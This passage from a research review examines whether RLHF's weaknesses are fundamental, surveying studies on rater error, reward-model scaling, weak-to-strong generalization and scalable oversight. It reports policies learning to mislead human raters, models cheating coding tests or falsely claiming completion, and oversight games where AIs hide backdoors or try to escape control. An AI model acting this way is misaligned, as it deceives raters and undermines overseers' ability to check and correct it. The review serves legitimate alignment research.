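Many studies stop after the third step because training policies is expensive, but stopping there can make raters look better than they are. Suppose raters approve 5% of wrong answers because one style, which accounts for one wrong answer in twenty, always fools them. A policy trained on their approval can learn to write in that style, and its wrong answers will then nearly always pass. If the raters instead approved a random 5% of wrong answers, the policy would have no such style to learn. Both groups of raters have the same false positive rate before training, so a study has to train policies to tell them apart.

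The fifth step shows whether better raters are also harder to mislead. If a policy trained on hurried judgements fools hurried raters but not experts, that suggests expert judgements could have prevented the problem. If a policy trained on the experts' judgements fools the experts too, expertise alone isn't enough.

### When raters approved more wrong answers after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured real people's false positive rate before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark, which had about 34 tests per problem on average.

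For question answering, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to earlier human judgements of this task, and another against a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming experiment is therefore not RLHF under the narrow boundary, although its reward correlated with human judgements (0.59) almost as well as different people's judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

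The raters were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had dismissed other candidates during training for blind agreement, cheating or carelessness. Raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they could write and run their own tests on the programs. They earned more for correct judgements.

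| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although correctness barely improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise in that rate. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

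The trained policies' outputs had become harder to check. They contained more plausible made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on testing them. One program passed all four tests that a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

Wen and colleagues checked whether raters had made less effort after RLHF. On the questions, raters used the full three minutes in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more varied tests. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. But these checks can't show whether more time would have helped, because raters were already at or near the limit. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read the passage for a question.

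The researchers also trained policies to maximize a reward based on the correct answers instead of one that imitated human approval. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What a re-examination found

Wen and colleagues presented the behaviour as an unintended result of ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the question-answering set-up was far from ordinary. The training software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o, which they used to compare the full and shortened stories, classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story,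 so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using the newer Llama 3.1, step-by-step reasoning and complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy remained close to chance. Access to the story therefore made a large difference, but because they changed the policy's and the reward model's access together, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed reward.

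They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in this setting, but in their own control run, accuracy no longer fell as proxy reward rose, even with the text still missing. The change of model or prompting must therefore also have mattered.

In their re-examination, Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the original study's human ratings, task-specific reward or programming training. But they found that its software had cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They think the general risk is real but expect the published effects to be inflated.

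In correspondence with them, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic because real raters also lack time to check long sources. If that is the right reading, the experiment simulates badly informed raters. It is good evidence that training on such judgements can produce more convincing errors, but little evidence about whether well-informed raters would have the same problem. The question-answering task gives some reason for optimism. Its answer key came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so careful readers can find the right answers, at least when nobody is arguing for the wrong ones. A useful follow-up would give raters the complete stories and train separate policies on judgements made in 3, 15 and 60 minutes.

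### Time, practice, pay and expertise

Jain and colleagues offer indirect evidence on whether extra time helps raters. When they repeated their fact-checking study with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. They credit practice, but the workers had also slowed from about 25 ratings an hour in the first study to an average of 13 across the later experiments. The extra time may explain some of the improvement, and so may weaker raters dropping out of the pool. Assigning new and practised raters at random to short and long time limits would separate the effects of practice and time.

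There is only weak evidence on whether financial incentives make raters more accurate. Recchia and colleagues told half of their 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus and found no significant effect on accuracy. However, the bonus depended on the accuracy of a chatbot that imitated the participants' way of questioning the model, not on their own answers. They would earn it only if the chatbot became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, and nobody did. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct judgement of an argument and $1.50 for an incorrect one, but they offered this to everyone, so their study can't show what effect the incentive had.

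None of these studies trained separate policies on the judgements of experts and non-experts. Wen and colleagues list the lack of variation in rater ability as a limitation. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, experts did much better than unaided participants, which suggests that expert judgements would contain far fewer errors on such tasks. It is unknown whether a policy trained on expert judgements would learn to exploit the remaining errors.

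### Evidence helps more than verdicts

AI assistance has received more study than pay or expertise. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, so raters could have become more accurate just by copying it. The researchers therefore focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. On these it was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than the raters were.

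Different groups of raters, about 72 people each, saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement. Seeing this material raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's own verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

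Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts were even more accurate when the fact-checker was right (84–86%). But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

For RLHF, the losses matter more than this average suggests. If raters approve whatever an assistant approves, training will reward the policy for fooling the assistant and push it towards errors the assistant misses. A small loss of accuracy on current answers could then become a large one on the trained policy's answers. Jain and colleagues didn't train a policy on their ratings, so they couldn't test this.

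Assistance also helped less in the later experiments, whose raters were more experienced. Quotations no longer produced a significant improvement, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced accuracy. This complicates one of the paper's main results. A system in which the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest was 89.3% accurate with unaided people and 91.3% accurate with people who saw the quotations. But the aided ratings came from a later experiment, open to workers who had already practised. By the final round, the system reached 90.3% with unaided people, so practice may account for part of the two-point gain.

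### Critiques and debate

The summarisation study by Saunders and colleagues also tested an AI critic as a remedy for the errors that raters missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied another critic, CriticGPT, which is OpenAI's model for finding bugs in code. Jain and colleagues call the result mixed because the critic did better than individual people, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. A critic that reports more real flaws may also report more false ones, and someone then has to tell the two apart.

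Such a study should test assistance on wrong answers from a policy that has already learned to satisfy raters. Wen and colleagues observe that, apart from the work of Saunders and colleagues, most studies of assistance haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. In Wen and colleagues' own study, raters looked first for common bugs, such as reading past the end of a list, and the policy made fewer of those after RLHF. A critic that is good at finding common bugs might therefore look much less useful after RLHF than before it.

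In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an opponent can attack them. Jain and colleagues read the earlier experiments as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a long text. In their own study, one group of raters saw an AI-written case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". Seeing both didn't help when the fact-checker was right or hurt when it was wrong, and the raters may have ignored them.

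Recchia and colleagues ran a similar test with questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant got four questions, chosen so that the model's initial answer was right on exactly three. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before questioning the model. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. When the model's answer was wrong, however, those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate.

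That result is encouraging, because approving wrong answers is the failure that matters most in RLHF. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis, and the same participants gave less accurate estimates of how likely they were to be right. The two groups together were 71% accurate, significantly worse than the model's 75%. In a second study, the researchers gave some participants a research plan written by the model to help them check its claims online, and found no overall advantage.

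These results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better only where people alone had outperformed the AI. So assistance may be most reliable on tasks where raters need it least, which is a reason to doubt that it can keep improving judgements as tasks get harder.

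### What would count as a floor in rater quality

The floor for one group of raters can be far above the floor for another, as these invented false positive rates show:

| Raters | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 60% | 34% | 32% |
| Experts | 35% | 12% | 5% |

Non-experts level off at around 30%. If an experimenter had tested only them, the failure would look fundamental, although experts with enough time almost eliminate it. Evidence for a floor in rater quality has to come from the best combination of expertise, time, tools and assistance that developers could afford. Three findings together would make a strong case:

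- The best raters still approve wrong answers more often than the tolerance allows, and extra time or better tools no longer reduce the rate.
- Several of these raters make the same mistakes, so voting doesn't remove them.
- RLHF raises their false positive rate even when they supplied the training judgements, and new judgements of the updated policy's answers don't bring it back down.

The third finding matters most for the claim that people can be misled and their evaluations gamed, a limitation Casper and colleagues call fundamental. If each new round of judgements by good raters removed the errors the policy had just learned to exploit, the limitation might be tractable at a useful tolerance, even though raters would remain fallible.

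To measure this floor, experimenters need hidden answers that are right where even the best raters are wrong. These can come from exam keys, program tests, errors planted in otherwise correct work, or forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Experimenters can't measure the floor directly on questions that no expert can settle. They can instead use weaker models as stand-ins for people, but they must assume that the two fail in similar ways.

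### When the assistant does the rating

Someone who thinks the limitation is fundamental can object that any success with strongly assisted raters should be credited to AI feedback, not to RLHF. Under the narrow boundary, this is true of some systems. In the 91.3% system of Jain and colleagues, the AI judged about 85% of the sentences without any human involvement, so the system's labels would mostly be AI feedback. Judgements by people who saw only quotations would still count as human.

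In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues place the transition at the point where human judgement stops being the main way of evaluating each new answer. An experimenter can test for this by comparing the judgements of unaided people, assisted people and the assistant alone on the same answers. Suppose unaided people approve 40% of wrong answers, and both the assistant and the people it assists approve 10%. The human judgements have then added nothing measurable, unless the assistant and the assisted people make different mistakes. If assisted people approve only 4%, they are contributing something the assistant lacks.

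How people correct the model also matters. In 72 conversations, participants in Recchia and colleagues' study reached the right answer although the model was initially wrong. In 20 of these, the model had already switched to the right answer by itself and didn't clearly contradict it later. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning. Participants in those 40 conversations were exercising judgement, even though nearly all their information came from the model.

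The objection is harder to answer if developers trained the assistant on the judgements of ordinary raters. It may then have learned to overlook the errors those raters miss, and both the assistant and the people using it could approve them. Comparing assistants with different training histories and planting errors of the kinds that unaided raters usually miss would both help to detect this. If assisted people catch those errors, overrule the assistant when it is wrong, and produce judgements that keep the trained policy's failure rate below the tolerance, the failure is tractable on that task even under the narrow boundary.

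## Testing whether the problem grows with model size

Raters who keep a failure below the tolerance in one model may not manage it in a larger one. If the failure rate rises as models grow and the raters stay the same, that is evidence of a fundamental limitation. But a "larger model" can mean a larger reward model, a larger policy or both, and these experiments test different claims:

| What grows | What stays the same | What the experiment tests |
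|---|---|---|
| The reward model | The comparisons and the policy | Whether the reward model was too small to learn what the raters' choices contain |
| The policy | The reward model | Whether a more capable policy gains less from the same reward, or exploits it more |
| The capability gap between the trained model and its raters | The raters | Whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do |

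Developers often enlarge the reward model and the policy together and keep hiring similar raters, so comparing two of their products doesn't separate the effects of these three factors.

### Larger reward models

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, fine-tuned a policy with 9 billion parameters and optimised it against reward models of 9 and 32 billion, both trained on the same data. Before this training, the policy averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Afterwards, with PPO, it averaged:

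| Answers sampled per prompt during training | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model improved results by only about a point, and by less when the policy sampled more answers. A second algorithm, GRPO, gave similar results. Most of the improvement from sampling more answers came from going from one answer per prompt to four, and progress slowed between 8 and 16.

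Best-of-N sampling with the same reward models produced much larger gains than reinforcement learning did. The reward models could therefore score good answers highly, but training failed to make the policy write them. This suggests that the optimisation stage is a bottleneck, and a better algorithm might remove it without any change to the raters.

Most of these results provide little evidence about rater errors, because the reward models learned mathematics and code from labels of correct and incorrect answers. The smaller reward model did clearly better on AlignBench, which covers general chat and was the closest thing to a test of human preferences. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have overfitted noise in the preference data.

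In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested which preferences a larger reward model learns better. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum StackExchange, using readers' votes to determine which answer was preferred. With more training, all three models got steadily better at recognising answers that were well written but wrong, off-topic or incomplete. On questions with a checkable answer, the 72B model improved on all the tests, the 7B model got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 1.5B model didn't generalise to any of them. More training didn't improve any of the models on subjective preferences, where the 7B and 72B models performed about equally well.

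The paper also contains a cleaner comparison of sizes. For this, the researchers fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on the same 800,000 or so comparisons from a public dataset, without the StackExchange stage. Some of the accuracies, adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, were:

| The reward model has to | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct answer to a knowledge question | 68.0% | 79.0% |
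| Pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| Reject a well-written but wrong or irrelevant answer | 83.4% | 87.9% |
| Agree with users of a chatbot-comparison site | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| Pick the less harmful answer | 62.9% | 60.5% |

If a policy's wrong answers go unpenalized because its reward model can't detect them, a larger reward model may well help, which would make the failure tractable.

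Wang and colleagues found that the tests were partly responsible for the weak results on subjective preferences, which look like a limit that scaling can't overcome. Early in training, their reward model agreed with 82% of votes when readers had preferred the longer answer and with only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. It relied less on length with more data and larger models. But some of the subjective tests used judges who favoured long answers, so a reward model scored lower as it became less biased. After the researchers adjusted for style, the 72B model beat the 7B model on two of the three subjective tests. More training still didn't help, and they leave the reason unresolved.

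### Larger policies with the same reward

Hou and colleagues also trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32B reward model. The average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. They call this inverse scaling and consider it more worrying than the small gains from other kinds of scaling.

I doubt that smaller gains for larger policies are evidence that a problem grows, partly because a stronger policy has fewer errors left to remove. The 9B policy started at about 32% on these benchmarks, so a gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. If the 200B policy started at 71% (an invented figure), a gain of 1.9 points would remove the same share. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, which counts somewhat against the idea that large policies had outgrown their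 reward model.

Gao and colleagues ran a small version of this experiment with a gold reward. They optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger policy gained less, but it did not overoptimise more. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical.

Experiments that measure reward hacking directly have found trends in both directions. Pan and colleagues (2022) found that when agents were trained on hand-made proxy rewards, more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones, sometimes with a sudden drop in true reward past some level of capability. But the study of models that read images found that larger models hacked the crudest reward less.

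More capable policies may be better at finding whatever behaviour the proxy rewards most. In the image study, the intended behaviour scored highest, and needless refusals increased the score only for models too weak to recognise a risky question. Where an exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, as it did in some of Pan and colleagues' environments, a more capable policy should do more damage. An experimenter could test this by training the same range of policies on two versions of a reward, one in which the intended behaviour scores highest and one in which an exploit does. If hacking rises with size only in the second version, the trend is a property of that reward and is weak evidence about larger models in general.

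### Comparing generations of models

Developers' own reports show that recent models still cheat. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports two figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates are high, but they don't show a trend, because they measure different behaviours in models from different companies. They also don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary use, since these tasks had no honest way to succeed.

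Even figures for successive models from one company would not isolate the effect of size. Besides its size, a new model usually differs in its pretraining data, raters, reward models and safety training, and developers may have trained it against hacks they found in the previous one. The rate of hacking might therefore fall because a patch worked, or rise because the model had more reinforcement learning on code.

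Developers also give stronger models harder tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues observe that cheating seems to get worse on harder tasks. Suppose an older and a newer model both cheat on 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If hard tasks make up 20% of the older model's test and 60% of the newer model's, the measured rate doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the newer model is no more inclined to cheat.

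Comparing models of several sizes from one release, all trained on the same data with the same rewards, avoids most of these problems. An experimenter who still wants to compare generations can run the old and new models on identical tasks, with the same instructions and number of attempts, and report cheating separately for tasks that each model can solve honestly. The experimenter can then fairly compare how much the two products cheat, but can't tell what causes the difference.

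### Trends that turned round

Trends with size can also reverse. In 2022 the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Eleven of the more than eighty submissions won third prizes, but none met the criteria for a higher prize. *Inverse Scaling*, the paper on the results, explains that many tasks didn't sufficiently show real-world consequences.

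In one of the winning tasks, a model must choose "dog" or "pigeon" to complete "A beagle is not a type of ___". Small models perform at about chance, but *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that many model families did worse than chance once their training took more than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. These models chose "dog" because they had learned to associate beagles with dogs but still overlooked the "not".

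In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with model size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose again, and on one it rose throughout.

They suggest that each task contains a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. With two options, let $t$ be the chance that a model does the true task and $d$ the chance that it falls for the distractor when it doesn't. If it otherwise guesses, its accuracy is

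$$t + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)(1-d).$$

In an invented example, a small model with $t = d = 0$ scores 50%, a medium one with $t = 0.1$ and $d = 0.7$ scores about 24%, and a large one with $t = 0.8$ and $d = 0.9$ scores 81%. An experimenter who tested only the small and medium models would see the score fall steeply and might predict that the large model would almost always be wrong.

The upturn doesn't show that size solved these tasks. Wei and colleagues note that the largest model often did no better than the smallest, and on some tasks even the best result was close to chance or well below it. Adding one worked example to the prompt changed the trend on all four tasks where performance still fell with size, so a trend can depend on the prompt as well as on the range of model sizes tested. Trends can also reverse from improvement to decline, as on one task where performance with step-by-step reasoning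 rose with size and then slipped slightly for the largest model.

More recent work suggests that inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger open models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark, 115 problems in all. The average effect on these problems was very large, but some of it may come from selecting problems on which larger models did worse. Testing a new set of models on the same problems would show how much of the effect remains. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls as models use more computation per answer, so experiments need to control this as well as model size.

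Most of these experiments didn't involve human feedback, so they are useful here for their method, not as evidence about RLHF. A failure that worsens over three or four model sizes, as some measures of sycophancy have, supports a claim only about those sizes. To extend the claim to larger models, an experimenter needs a reason for the trend, such as evidence that larger models are better at a distractor task, and at least one much larger model on which to check the prediction.

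### Weak supervisors and strong students

None of this yet tests what happens when a model knows more than its raters. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human rater:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
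3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

Their measure is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

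Results varied by task. On 22 language benchmarks, PGR rose with the student's size. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even under very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as student size increased and was close to zero under the weakest supervisors. The task that matters most here is predicting human preferences from the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. On that task, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in training compute. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability unless developers add something to it.

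PGR has to be read carefully, because the ceiling moves as the student grows:

| Student (invented numbers) | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 60% | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Large | 60% | 74% | 95% | 40% |

The large student recovers less of the gap but makes fewer mistakes. A falling PGR therefore shows that weak supervision wastes more of the model's ability, not that the failure rate grows. The PGR is also unstable when the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the ceiling. If they score 78% and 80%, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy moves the PGR by 50 points. Someone testing a limitation should report all three accuracies with the PGR and compare the student's error rate with the tolerance.

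More weak labels won't fix the problem, because with unlimited weak labels, simple training should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy against the correct labels rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling, but finding that point requires correct labels, which real developers wouldn't have.

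Changing how the student learns from the labels was more successful. One method rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the text of the answers, without preferences, which raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. Combining this with ideal stopping brought PGR to between 30% and 40%. If people had supplied the labels, all of these methods would still be RLHF under the narrow boundary, so the improvements count as evidence that the problem is tractable.

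Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately students judged existing answers. They left optimising a policy against those students to future work, so even a high PGR might drop under such optimisation.

Later studies mostly confirm that a wide gap is a problem. In an image-recognition version of the test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the weak model's quality and the training objective. Developers can change both, at least while better supervisors exist.

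### When the stronger model is an adversary

The students in these experiments did not try to get past their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one side does. An overseer, which they call the Guard, tries to catch or stop an opponent, the Houdini. Each model gets a rating for each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where a Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

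$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
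|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much the best, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

The estimates already assume help from intermediate models. The trusted overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. The estimates use the best number of steps for each game. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. When the overseer is at a disadvantage even against an equally capable opponent, a single step appears to be best.

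The overseer's and opponent's individual capabilities matter as well as the gap between them. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, but more capable opponents hardly did. Based on those trends, giving the opponent another 400 points would barely affect the outcome of a game, while taking 400 points from the overseer would make it much harder for the overseer to win. A study that reports only "a gap of 400 points" hides this difference. The natural test for RLHF is to keep the overseer fixed and strengthen the model it oversees, because human raters won't improve as fast as models do.

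A trend can have a harmless cause. Engels and colleagues found that stronger models won more often as attackers in Backdoor Code only because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

The games used prompted models, and nobody trained a model on the overseer's decisions. The researchers name RLHF as a setting to test next. Their estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. I would put little weight on the individual percentages and more on how much the results differ across the four games, which makes it unlikely that one curve will describe how supervision fails in general.

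### Whether the results carry over to models beyond their raters

There is reason for optimism because a supervisor may not have to teach a strong model anything new. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write a complicated program should also be able to tell whether the program does what the user asked, so the labels only have to bring out that ability. In their experiments, the student models outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, and larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

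"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also gives two reasons why its results may be too favourable. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may easily imitate a human rater's mistakes, whereas pretraining never taught GPT-4 to imitate a smaller model. Second, people had already written about many of the test tasks, so the student may have seen good answers during pretraining. Knowledge that no human has could be harder to draw out. One experiment offers some reassurance on the second point. An old image classifier supervised newer models that had never seen a classification label, and the newer models still did significantly better than their supervisor.

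Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic. They consider a plan in which AI agents do an increasing share of the research needed to make the next generation safe, and they assume the agents don't try to sabotage it. Some of this work, such as deciding how much a test on today's model reveals about a more capable one, has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about it is systematically wrong. Training on human approval would then select for errors that reviewers don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't make, and rely on arguments that nobody can follow.

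Their second worry is that studies may share errors. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be close to 20%. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. Yang and colleagues similarly consider rewards more open to correlated errors and exploitation when they rest on less independent evidence.

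Models trained on many checkable tasks already do well on uncheckable ones, such as writing, and someone could cite this as evidence of good generalisation. Bowkis and colleagues answer that the quality of writing is hard to define but easy for people to judge, so ordinary feedback works. Success at writing therefore doesn't show that the same training will work where the feedback is wrong. They also argue that science normally corrects such errors by trial and error, which is too dangerous if the error is deploying a misaligned model.

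Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment of its own. It gives good reasons why undetected errors could accumulate, but it doesn't show how often they would, or that better-supported raters would miss them. It does weaken the common inference that a method that works for supervising models less capable than people will also work for more capable ones. Success with the less capable models is only modest evidence of that, because someone can always check whether the method worked on them.

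Both sides propose experiments that would narrow the disagreement. Burns and colleagues suggest having children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest current models, which would replace a small model's mistakes with human ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, as in sandwiching, and research problems solved only after the model's training data ends. In either design, the experimenters could measure failure at several small capability gaps, publish a prediction for a larger one and test it. A series of correct predictions would make extrapolation more credible. Problems whose answers will become known later could extend the series slightly past what experts can judge today. But waiting for the outcome is not a safe way to test whether a new model is covertly pursuing aims of its own, which is the question that most concerns Bowkis and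 colleagues.

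## Testing whether targeted fixes run out

Developers usually try to fix a failure before they know whether it will grow with model size, and the results of those fixes are also evidence about whether the failure is tractable. Targeted fixes should keep reducing a tractable failure, but it is hard to tell when they have stopped working, because almost any series of fixes brings smaller gains as it goes on.

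### Absolute and proportional returns

The table follows two invented failures through three rounds of fixes:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A: rate | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Points removed | | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Share removed | | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Failure B: rate | 20% | 12% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| Points removed | | 8 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Share removed | | 40% | 12.5% | 3.8% |

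Each fix lowers both failure rates by fewer percentage points than the one before. For A, this is only because there is less of the failure left to remove. Every fix halves the rate, and three more that work as well would bring it to about 0.3%. For B, each fix also removes a smaller share of the remaining failures, which suggests that the rate has a floor.

Three successive rates are enough for a rough estimate of where the floor lies. If each fix removes the same share of whatever lies above a floor $F$, then rates $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ give

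$$F = \frac{x_0x_2 - x_1^2}{x_0 + x_2 - 2x_1}.$$

The first three rates for B give a floor of 10.2%, and the last three give 10.0%. The rates for A give zero.

Measurement error makes this less certain. With 1,000 test prompts per round, the standard error is about one point, more than twice the last gain for B. After the first round, B's rates also fit a steady relative reduction of 8% per round, which would give 12%, 11.0% and 10.2%. That trend has no floor and would reach 2% after about 20 more rounds.

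Counting rounds can also mislead when some fixes cost more than others. If the first fix for A cost $10,000 and each later one cost ten times as much as the one before, the sixth would cost a billion dollars, and counting rounds would make A look far cheaper to remove than it is. Counting rounds could also make B look more expensive to remove than it is, because developers tend to try their best ideas first and then make small adjustments, so the later rounds may have involved much less effort. Plotting the failure rate against cost avoids both mistakes.

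### Why a floor for one fix is not a floor for RLHF

B's pattern can arise when a failure has several causes and all the fixes address the same one. Suppose a chatbot invents citations in 20% of its answers, half of them because raters can't check sources and half because the reward model gives higher scores to long reference lists. Even fully correcting that bias in the reward model would leave a failure rate of 10%. Letting raters look up the sources might remove the rest.

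The evidence for a fundamental limitation is stronger if unrelated fixes stop at the same level. If better raters, a larger reward model and fresh comparisons each leave a failure rate of 10%, experimenters can check whether the same prompts fail each time. If two fixes leave failures on unrelated sets of prompts, using both might leave only 1%, but if the same prompts fail after every fix, combining the fixes probably won't help. Some of the remaining failures may also come from errors in the test. When the answer key is wrong for 3% of prompts, even a perfect model appears to fail on 3%, so experts should re-grade the failures that remain.

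Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) give an example in *HARVE* of one fix stalling where another went much further. They tested reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers, each pairing a good answer with a "hacked" one that had a flaw such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat. For each reward model, they targeted the three or four kinds of flaw in legal and compliance answers that fooled it most.

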